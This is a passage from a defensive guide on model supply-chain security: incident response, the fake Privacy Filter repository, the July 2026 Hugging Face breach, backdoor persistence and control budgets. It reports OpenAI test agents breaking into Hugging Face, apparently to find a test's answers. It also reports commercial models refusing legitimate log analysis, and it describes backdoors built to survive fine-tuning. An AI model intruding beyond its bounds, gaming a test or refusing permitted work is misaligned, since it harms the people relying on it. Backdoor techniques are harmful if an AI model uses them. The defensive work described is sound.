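| Review failures and write the report | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 95 | 21 |

The first test takes about 12 working days, so the group has to build it before a production request arrives. Setting up and trying out a backdoor scanner might add two days. A later test takes less than three working days, which fits within the five that the group allows for judging fitness.

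The computing for this test would cost about $30. The test has about 5,700 prompts, including the 400 that contain guessed triggers. At 500 tokens per reply, the model would write about 2.9 million tokens, which would take roughly 50 minutes on a graphics processor that produces 1,000 tokens a second. Ten hours at $3 an hour would leave time to rerun the test, run it on the current model, and label the replies with a second model.

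Monitoring takes more time than the test, since reading 200 conversations a week at a minute each adds up to over 170 hours a year. If the group doesn't have time for all of this, it could first restrict the ticket tool, then start with 100 customer questions and 300 leakage attempts and accept the weaker limit of 1% on leaks.

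## Responding when an adopted model proves compromised

Staff may learn of a problem with a model through a monitoring alert, a customer's complaint or a security company's report. They need to identify the kind of problem before they act, because each kind requires a different first step.

| What happened | What is at risk | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A model file or script ran malicious code | The machine, and every account it could reach | Disconnect the machine |
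| The model has hidden bad behavior | The people who use it, and every model derived from it | Take it out of production |
| The hub reports a breach, and nobody knows yet whether models changed | Anything downloaded since the breach began | Stop new downloads and compare stored hashes |

A compromised model may have a backdoor in its weights, which remains after staff wipe their laptops. Alternatively, loading the model may have run code that stole the group's cloud keys, which a thief can still use after the group switches models. If staff can't tell which happened, they should assume that code ran, because a thief can use stolen credentials while they investigate.

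### The response in order

This order suits incidents in which malicious code ran. If the problem is the model's behavior, step 7 comes first, and steps 3 and 4 matter only if the model could use tools or access credentials.

1. *Block the files.* An administrator adds the SHA-256 hashes of the harmful files to the registry's block list, along with the repository and publisher. A hash matches only one exact file, and the publisher may have uploaded others, sometimes to a second site. ThreatRoundup reports that one of the accounts behind the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 also had a model on Ollama's site.

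2. *Find every machine that loaded the model.* The inventory gives a first list, the registry's logs add recent downloads, and a disk search for the hashes finds copies that colleagues passed on. If no log shows whether a machine loaded the file or only stored it, assume it loaded the file.

3. *Isolate those machines.* Staff disconnect them from the network but leave them running, because the memory may show what the code did. Anyone who plans to investigate should copy the disk before wiping it.

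4. *Replace every credential the process could reach.* This has to happen on a clean machine, or the malware may steal the new credentials too. The list should cover everything the process could read, even if the logs don't show a theft. In Hugging Face's own breach, a simple log search found only a quarter of the secrets because the intruder had encoded its traffic, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The intruder also took a key for signing identity tokens and made its own valid ones, so replacing tokens but not the key would have left it with access.

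5. *Keep a copy of the repository.* Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories in JFrog's November case on the day they appeared, ThreatRoundup reports. A second person should therefore save the files while others work on the first four steps. An encrypted archive stops anyone from opening them by accident.

6. *Trace the derivatives.* Fine-tuned, quantized and converted copies have different hashes, so the search in step 2 won't find them.

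7. *Roll back.* The group restores the last version from before the earliest sign of tampering, on newly built servers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists immutable infrastructure, meaning servers that staff replace instead of repairing, among the measures that worked.

8. *Notify.* The list may include staff, customers, the hub, the real publisher, an insurer and a regulator. Under EU data protection law, an organization normally has 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to tell the regulator.

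Most of these steps depend on records that somebody made before the incident.

| Step | Record needed | Fallback if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Hashes of every file, including pickles since converted | Block by name, and miss renamed copies |
| Find | Where each model runs; registry download logs | Search every disk |
| Isolate | Each machine's owner, with a weekend contact | Disconnect a whole team |
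| Replace credentials | Which credentials each account and machine holds | Replace everything the machine's users have |
| Keep a copy | The exact commit in use | Save every commit still on the hub |
| Trace derivatives | The parent of each derived model | Ask staff and read training scripts |
| Roll back | The previous lock file, model files and container image | Switch the service off |
| Notify | What data each service can read; notice periods in contracts | Assume the process read everything |

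### The fake OpenAI repository

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal details in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes an impostor that the security company HiddenLayer found on 7 May near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. The impostor's model card was a near-exact copy of OpenAI's, except for instructions to clone the repository and run a script.

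The script only appeared to load a model. A function named `_verify_checksum_integrity` then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cloud tokens. The attacker could change the command without touching the repository, so pinning a commit would not have kept the command from changing. Turning off `trust_remote_code` would not have helped either, because users ran the script themselves.

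HiddenLayer counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and called the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is strongest for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. It published no comparable analysis of the downloads, and nobody knows how many people ran the script, so the download count can't be used to estimate the number of victims. The high count probably attracted some victims, though, since many practitioners choose between similar models by popularity.

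Suppose a researcher in the 40-person group wanted to use Privacy Filter to clean the customer questions for the acceptance test and ran the script on a Windows laptop.

HiddenLayer published hashes for two versions of `loader.py`. The second was in six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April, under names such as `DeepSeek-V4-Pro`. The group should block both hashes, all seven repositories and the attacker's network addresses. A scan of the Hugging Face cache would miss the files on the laptop, because the researcher cloned the repository with Git. Searching the disk for the hashes would find them, and a DNS lookup of the attacker's server from a machine would suggest that the script had run there. The fetched command fails on Mac and Linux, so those machines were probably not compromised.

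*Isolating the laptop and replacing credentials.* HiddenLayer's first notice, published the same afternoon, recommended an antivirus scan. A later, more detailed version told users to treat the machine as fully compromised and wipe it rather than clean it. The malware tries to disable Windows' malware scanning and deletes the scheduled task that started it, so a clean scan would prove little. The group should recheck an advisory for several days, because the first version may recommend too little. HiddenLayer also warns against logging in to anything from the laptop before wiping it. A stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without a password or second factor, so the researcher has to end all open sessions as well as change passwords.

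Hugging Face has removed the repository, but the researcher's clone is still on the disk, and someone should copy it before the disk is wiped. The clone won't include the command that ran, because that came from an outside site.

The researcher hadn't trained anything on the fake model, so there are no derivatives to trace. If the laptop held a token that could write to the registry or to the group's own repositories on the hub, someone has to check the models there against their recorded hashes. The researcher then gets a freshly installed laptop and requests the real Privacy Filter through the registry. The compromised laptop also held customer questions with personal details still in them, so the group may have to tell a regulator and the customers concerned.

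### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, organizations that used Hugging Face learned that an intruder had broken into it and been active from 9 to 13 July. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's test agents. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and to several credentials used by its services. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site), and had verified its published packages and container images. It was still assessing whether the breach had affected customers' data. As a precaution, it recommended that users replace their access tokens and review recent account activity.

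On 27 July, Hugging Face published a much longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the hacking test. The agents seem to have been looking for the test's answers.

According to noze, the longer account also revealed that the intruder had gained write access to Hugging Face's source code. The company's review found no unauthorized changes, but noze notes that no independent investigator had confirmed this. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that even if no package was tampered with, someone may have had the access to publish a tampered one. Many organizations run Hugging Face's libraries as well as its models, so they needed to consider both.

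An organization with stored hashes didn't have to rely only on Hugging Face's word.

| What to check | How | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Production files approved before 9 July | Hash them again and compare with the lock files | The files are the ones approved before the breach |
| The same commits on the hub today | Download them to quarantine and compare with the lock files | The hub now supplies the approved files |
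| Models first downloaded from 9 July onward | Compare with a copy from the publisher's own site, or with hashes another organization recorded earlier | The copies agree, though both could be bad |
| Hugging Face libraries installed from 9 July onward | Compare with a hash recorded before 9 July, if that version is old enough | The package hasn't changed since then |

A mismatch in the second row would be strong evidence of tampering, because a commit should always refer to the same files. A match doesn't show what the hub supplied on 11 July, so the group would also check its registry logs for downloads between 9 and 16 July. A pass from Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` is weaker evidence, because an intruder who controlled the hub might change the checksums along with the files.

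If each of the 36 models in the group's inventory were 16 gigabytes, downloading them all again at 1 gigabit per second would take about an hour and a quarter, and hashing them would take another ten minutes. If the group had not stored hashes and its code had still loaded from `main`, it could not have checked what its servers had fetched that week.

Replacing tokens is quick if only the caching proxy has one, and slow if 40 researchers each have several in scripts and notebooks. Tokens that can upload files should be replaced first, since a thief could use one to publish under the group's name. Sometimes the hub revokes tokens before its users replace them. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that Hugging Face revoked some of the tokens after an earlier breach exposed secrets stored in Spaces. A service that downloads its model at startup would fail if its token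 had been revoked, so the group should record which services use which token.

### A model ready for the investigation

Hugging Face first gave commercial AI models more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyze. The models refused much of the work because their safety rules couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines. It says that the analysis took hours instead of days and that no attack data or credentials left its systems.

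Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident". It doesn't seem to be the only company affected by model refusals. A security director at another company told SC Media that he still uses an older Anthropic model because newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis.

A self-hosted model for investigations is a third-party model too, so the group has to approve, pin and test it like any other. It should do this before an incident, because the normal review is far too slow to complete during one. The acceptance test should include old attack logs, to confirm that the model will analyze them. The model will read text that an attacker wrote, which may include instructions aimed at it, so it should run without internet access or tools that can change other systems.

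Running a large model may be too expensive for a group of 40, and a person can read the logs from one laptop. The group could instead choose a smaller model that runs on its existing hardware, or arrange in advance for an outside firm to help. OpenAI and Anthropic also have restricted programs that give approved security teams access to their models for this kind of work, but an organization would have to apply before it needed access and send its logs to an outside company.

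### Whether to keep a fine-tuned derivative

An organization may have spent months fine-tuning a model before anyone discovers a problem with the original. If the malicious code was in a script and the original weights match the genuine publisher's file, a fine-tuned model trained on a clean machine should be safe to keep. If the original weights have a backdoor, the fine-tuned model may have inherited it.

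The best argument for keeping a derivative of a compromised model is that more training can weaken a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that representative attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues also saw a backdoor weaken as training continued on clean text.

A weakened backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, who can type the trigger more than once. If a trigger that used to work every time now works 30% of the time, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

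An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training examples. P-Trojan, a method described in the same 2025 paper, searches for trigger words that make the adjustments strengthening the backdoor similar to those improving ordinary work. The user's own fine-tuning then reinforces the backdoor instead of erasing it. Training methods meant to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills also helped preserve the backdoor.

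*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that write software using tools. Its method strengthens an existing backdoor and makes it more compatible with later training, first on examples and then by reward, so that the model still makes a malicious tool call when the trigger appears. An organization that discovers a backdoor usually won't know which kind it has.

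Testing can't rule out a backdoor in a model derived from the compromised one, for the same reason that a clean acceptance test couldn't rule one out in the original. Testers who know the trigger can try it on the derivative and should discard the model if it works. If it doesn't, the model may still respond to a variation of the trigger or to a second one that nobody has found.

An organization should by default discard any model derived from the compromised one and train a replacement from a clean base model. It can reuse the training data and scripts, unless the old model wrote some of the data, since backdoored models sometimes reproduce the poisoned examples they were trained on. The replacement needs its own acceptance test, and any adapters need retraining too.

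The group could reasonably keep the old derivative in use briefly if it has no tools or credentials, a person reads everything it produces, and the approval record has an end date. A customer-facing service doesn't meet those conditions, so the group could switch to its previous model until the new one is ready.

Quantized copies are easy to remake, so there is little reason to keep a suspect one. When an alarm concerns only one version of a model, quantized copies need their own investigation. *Mind the Gap* demonstrated an attack on three popular language models in which the full-precision weights seemed harmless and the malicious behavior appeared only after conversion to GGUF. The attack worked across nine GGUF compression types. If a quantized copy misbehaves and the original passes every test, the organization should still stop using the original until it knows whether the publisher's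 weights or its own conversion caused the fault.

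## Judging maturity and budgeting the work

An organization with some of these controls in place needs to know how far it has got and what the rest will cost. For ordinary open-source software, it can grade itself against the Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F). According to Microsoft's *Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F)*, the company has used the framework since 2019 and gave it to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, in August 2022. OpenSSF's *S2C2F incubation stage* lists four maintainers, three from Microsoft and one from Bloomberg.

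S2C2F is for organizations that use other people's software, while SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is for those that build software and want to prove how they built it.

### The threats and the four levels

OpenSSF lists 14 threats, gives a real case for nearly all of them, and names the framework level that addresses each. Half of the threats need Level 3. The table shows seven of the 14, and its last column adds a counterpart for models.

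| Threat | Software case | Level | Counterpart for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New license terms | node-ipc | 1 | A later version of a model comes with stricter terms |
| Compromised mirror | phpMyAdmin | 2 | Someone alters the copy in a mirror or cache |
| No more security fixes | log4net | 2 | The group runs an unsupported version of the loading library |
| Look-alike name | Fake npm packages | 3 | The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter |
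| Stolen publisher account | ua-parser-js | 3 | A thief uploads new weights under a trusted name |
| Source disappears | left-pad | 3 | The publisher deletes a model that servers fetch at startup |
| Tampering during the build | CCleaner | 4 | Someone poisons the training data |

Eight practices answer these threats: ingest, scan, inventory, update, audit, enforce, rebuild and fix. OpenSSF divides them into 25 requirements across four levels:

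- Level 1 has six requirements, including a local copy of each package, an inventory, and scans for known flaws and licenses. OpenSSF considers these the most common controls in the industry.
- Level 2 has seven, among them automated updates, hash checks and a plan for responding to incidents.
- Level 3 has six, which include scanning for malware before download and making developers use an approved source.
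- Level 4 has six, mostly about rebuilding packages from source code.

Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* recommends Level 3 as the goal and calls Level 4 "an aspirational North Star". OpenSSF explains that Level 4 costs a lot for the risk it removes, so it makes sense only for the most critical projects.

There is little evidence that the framework reduces harm. *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F* (White and Wheeler, 2022) quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich on the "massive success" of projects that adopted the framework, but gives no incident rates.

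### Translating the practices to models

Nguyen and colleagues observe that the supply chain for models increasingly resembles the one for software packages. The two are closely alike in practices for moving and recording files, but much less alike in practices that depend on having the source code.

| Practice | For software | For adopted models | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Keep a local copy of every package | Keep the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template in an internal registry | Yes |
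| Scan | Look for known flaws, malware and bad licenses | Scan files, review code and templates, and test behavior | With changes |
| Inventory | Know where each package runs | Know where each commit runs, and what the group derived from it | Yes |
| Update | Install fixes quickly, by machine if possible | Patch the loading software quickly, but treat new weights as a new model | With changes |
| Audit | Check hashes and where a package came from | Check hashes, and signatures where publishers provide them | Partly |
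| Enforce | Block unapproved sources | Block direct downloads from hubs | Yes |
| Rebuild | Compile the package again from source | Redo only conversions, compressed copies and code packages | Mostly no |
| Fix | Patch a serious flaw privately | Patch code or templates, and replace bad weights | Mostly no |

The *Inventory* practice applies to models almost unchanged. Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* explains that after an incident somebody has to delete the bad component from developers' desktops, the cache and the production service. Copies of a bad model are in the same places. The usual record for software is a bill of materials, a list of everything a program contains. Ngo, a Microsoft employee writing for the industry group SAFECode, describes a version for AI that adds the model's identity, license, architecture and training datasets. An organization that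 adopts a model can record these details only if the publisher disclosed them.

*Scanning* for known flaws means looking up a package's version in a public database. This works for packages such as Transformers or vLLM, and it is worth doing because language model projects often depend on packages with known flaws, according to research cited by Nguyen and colleagues. A backdoor in a model's weights probably won't be listed, so the group has to rely on file scans and its own tests.

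OpenSSF recommends updating a vulnerable package within 72 hours, because attackers exploited a flaw in SaltStack, a program for managing servers, within three days of its announcement. Attackers also took three days to reach OpenInfra Europe's Artifactory server in 2026. The 72-hour target therefore suits the registry and the loading library. Automatically updating weights, however, would put an untested model in front of customers, so a better target for weights is to withdraw, within 72 hours, any model that turns out to be malicious.

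*Rebuilding* mostly fails because a model's source is its training data and training code. Few publishers release all of both, and repeating the training would cost far more than most organizations can afford. Even a rebuilt model would be hard to use as a check on the published one, because large training runs rarely produce exactly the same weights twice. *Fixing* fails because nobody can yet reliably remove a backdoor from weights the way a developer can correct a line of code. The nearest equivalent is going back to an older model.

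S2C2F also differs from the earlier advice on registries. OpenSSF says its tools shouldn't need a central internal registry, because a registry takes a team to run and developers can go around it. This argument is stronger for packages than for models. A company may use thousands of packages, many of which bring in others automatically, while the research group has about 36 models and one main loading library. The framework still depends on some central storage, since it requires a caching server at Level 1 and an approved source at Level 3.

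### Other schemes that cover adopted models

OpenSSF doesn't appear to have published a version of S2C2F for models by late 2026. The highlights in its *AI One Pager Q4 2025* (2026) are a specification for signing models and a white paper on securing machine learning pipelines. The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, approved its own paper on signing, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Its *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) has a section on organizations that integrate and use models. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), participants at an industry meeting in September 2025 were still discussing how to extend SLSA to models.

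The closest thing to a graded scheme for adopted models is the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. One of its 12 chapters covers the supply chain for models, and another covers model behavior, which S2C2F leaves out. OWASP suggests using the standard to evaluate third-party models and recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. LRQA, a company that sells assurance services, reports in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the accompanying research wiki has 191 requirements. A group of 40 could start with the chapters on the supply chain and model behavior and add the rest later.

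Buyers can learn something about a publisher from schemes for software producers, if the publisher takes part. SLSA's *Build* warns that at its first level, a package's build record may be incomplete or unsigned. OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) sets levels by project size, and the first applies to any project, however few maintainers it has. General security schemes help less. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) reviews several, including the US Defense Department's five-level scheme with 171 practices, and finds that many barely mention supply chain risk.

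Brandes contrasts S2C2F, which grades an organization's practices, with his own rule, which grades one component in one use. An organization at Level 3 could therefore still have a model that shouldn't be in production.

### Scoring the research group

OpenSSF recommends interviewing a varied sample of teams and provides 21 example questions, such as whether a team uses lock files and whether it can block a known malicious package. The research group could interview one or two people from each project in an afternoon, then compare their answers with the inventory and the network logs.

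The scores below use the translated practices and count a requirement only if the whole group meets it. "Before" describes the group that loaded models from `main` with remote code turned on. "After" assumes the group has spent six months on the controls described in earlier sections and blocked direct downloads on servers but not on laptops.

| Practice | Requirements | Before | After | Still missing |
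|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingest | 4 | 1 | 3 | A copy of the model's source |
| Scan | 5 | 0 | 4 | A thorough search for undiscovered flaws |
| Inventory | 2 | 0 | 2 | Nothing |
| Update | 3 | 0 | 3 | Nothing, if automated updates cover only software |
| Audit | 4 | 0 | 2 | Proof of origin; verified bills of materials |
| Enforce | 2 | 0 | 1 | A block on laptops |
| Rebuild | 4 | 0 | 0 | Everything |
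| Fix | 1 | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Total | 25 | 1 | 15 | |

The group starts with one point, for using a well-known hub. After six months it meets all the requirements in Levels 1 and 2, and two of the six in Level 3. Of the other four, only the block on laptops is fully under its control. The group could partly meet the requirement on undiscovered flaws by reading code and running a backdoor scanner, but it can't copy training data that the publisher never released, or prove a model's origin without evidence from the publisher.

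Level 2 plus the laptop block is therefore a reasonable goal for most adopted models. Reaching Level 3 depends on the publishers, so if a manager insisted on it, staff might meet the requirements only on paper.

The score also leaves out two controls that matter a great deal for models. S2C2F doesn't require organizations to run a component in isolation or limit its credentials. It also has no requirement that covers whether a component behaves well, although one of the 21 interview questions is about integration tests. The group should add a line for each control to its scorecard. Otherwise, it could reach a high level while running an untested model with access to every customer's records.

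### A budget for 40 people

Published measurements of how much work these controls take for models are hard to find. The nearest evidence, such as the approval times in the JFrog survey described earlier, is about software packages. OpenSSF describes the team behind a central registry as extra overhead, and *The "4W+1H" of Software Supply Chain Security Checklist for Critical Infrastructure* (2025) calls the strongest controls, such as formal threat modeling, resource-intensive. Neither source gives the number of hours required.

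The figures below are therefore assumptions, and the group should replace them with its own records after three months. They use eight-hour days. In the low case the group keeps approved models in a shared folder, and in the high case it runs its own registry server.

| Setup task | Low (days) | High (days) | Why the cases differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of 36 models | 4 | 10 | Some models have no known owner or origin |
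| Rules, request form and automatic approval | 2 | 5 | More rules need testing |
| Registry | 3 | 15 | Shared folder, or a server and network block |
| Lock files and pre-load check | 2 | 5 | One service, or every project |
| Isolated machine and conversion | 2 | 4 | Container, or a virtual machine as well |
| In-house package for the current model's code | 1.5 | 2.5 | Length of the code |
| Acceptance test | 6 | 14 | Short test, or the full one and a backdoor scanner |
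| Response plan and rehearsal | 1 | 3 | Walk-through, or a live exercise |
| Staff training | 2.5 | 5 | Half an hour each, or an hour |
| Total | 24 | 63.5 | |

Once the controls are running, upkeep depends mainly on how many models people request.

| Monthly task | Low (hours) | High (hours) | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for experiments | 2 | 20 | 4 at 30 minutes, or 10 at 2 hours |
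| New production models | 4 | 16 | One every six months at 24 hours, or one a quarter at 48 |
| Patching and monitoring the registry | 2 | 12 | The high case includes weekend cover |
| Searches, records and expired approvals | 3 | 8 | |
| Reading customer conversations | 4 | 14 | 50 a week, or 200, at a minute each |
| Researchers' time lost to waiting | 6 | 50 | See below |
| Total | 21 | 120 | |

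A researcher waiting for approval can usually do something else, so the table assumes that each day of waiting wastes a quarter of a day. In the low case, one of the four monthly requests needs a review that takes three working days. In the high case, five of the ten need a review that takes five:

5 requests × 5 days × 0.25 = 6.25 days, or 50 hours

This is the largest item in the high case. If automatic approval handled eight of the ten requests instead of five, the lost time would fall to 20 hours a month, saving 45 working days a year. Safely extending automatic approval to more requests is probably the best use of an engineer's first free week.

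The delay for each new model would be:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, automatic approval | Same day | Same day |
| Experiment, with a review | 3 working days | 5 working days |
| Production | 5 working days | 10 working days |

The lost-time figures ignore production models, on the assumption that teams plan those launches in advance.

Setup and a full year of upkeep take about 56 working days in the low case and 244 in the high case. If a person works 220 days a year, that is a quarter of one job in the low case and slightly more than one job in the high case, or 0.6% to 2.8% of the group's total time. At an assumed $600 a day, the work costs about $33,000 to $146,000.

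Machines cost much less. One copy of every model takes 576 gigabytes, and keeping three versions of each on both of two separate servers takes about 3.5 terabytes. At an assumed 10 cents per gigabyte per month, storage costs $58 a month for the single copies or $346 for the larger set. The high case adds 100 hours a month on a rented graphics processor for isolated experiments, at $3 an hour, which brings the total for machines to about $7,800 a year. The budget leaves out the license fee for a commercial registry, which depends on the vendor's quote, and the servers that run the customer service, which the group needs anyway.

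### Do controls slow research down?

Researchers have a good case against heavy controls. They try many models and discard most of them, so a small delay for each model adds up over a project. Someone who has to wait a week for each candidate may test two instead of ten and miss the best one. Slow rules also encourage workarounds, so the organization bears the delay without getting the protection.

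The opposing view is that early isolation makes exploration faster, because researchers can try almost anything on a machine with no credentials and no route to the internet. Under the high-case assumptions, reviewing one experiment takes two hours of staff time and ten hours of waiting. If an isolated machine takes 32 hours to set up and copying a model onto it takes half an hour, each model that skips the review saves 11.5 hours. By the third model, the time saved exceeds the setup time.

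Isolation takes less staff time than a full review but more than no controls at all. With 120 models a year, it would take 92 hours in the first year and 60 in each later year. If cleaning up after one compromised laptop takes ten working days, or 80 hours, isolation would have to prevent about three such incidents every four years to break even on staff time alone. Malicious models are rare enough that the group may never see that many. The case for isolation therefore depends on what a thief could take. It is strong if the laptops hold cloud keys or customers' data, and weak for a student whose laptop holds only public datasets.

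The researchers are right that controls will slow down experiments that need live web access or confidential data. For other experiments, most of the delay in this budget comes from waiting for a reviewer, so a group worried about speed should cut reviews before it cuts isolation.

### Where to start

Brandes scores organizations from 0 to 3 on scrutiny, meaning how often outsiders or internal reviewers examine their decisions. A 0 is for informal settings and a 3 is for regulated or critical ones. He predicts that organizations under more scrutiny will have stronger controls for the same kind of component. The score helps in choosing a first step, because scrutiny affects what an organization has to prove as well as what it has to prevent.

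*A small academic lab* might have ten people, no security staff and a scrutiny score of 0. It should first run downloaded models under a separate account or on a spare machine without credentials. One person can set this up in a day or two, and it protects the lab even when nobody has time to review anything. Next, the lab should prefer safetensors files and specify a commit in every load call, which also helps other researchers reproduce its papers. A shared folder of models can come third, and the lab can do without a registry server or an approval committee.

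*A mid-sized company* with a few hundred staff and some customer-facing services would score 1 or 2. It should first inventory its models, starting with those in production. Several teams have probably adopted models without telling each other, and the company can't test or withdraw a model it doesn't know about. It should then pin and hash the production models, move experiments off machines that hold credentials, and write a short acceptance test for each customer-facing service. A registry is worth building once the inventory shows how many teams need the same models. Until then, a cloud catalog may be enough for some teams.

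*A regulated firm*, such as a bank or a hospital, scores 3 and will have to show an auditor what it runs and who approved it. It should start with a single controlled route into production that records every approval and blocks everything else, because records are much easier to create at the time than to reconstruct a year later. The firm probably already has a security team, network controls and a software approval process, which it can extend to cover models. At first, the block should only log direct downloads, because models already in production may depend on them. Those logs will also give the firm the start of an inventory. It should then add acceptance tests and a rehearsed response plan. If the firm lacks the staff to review model code, it can limit the route to models that a cloud provider evaluates and supports, and add its own tests.
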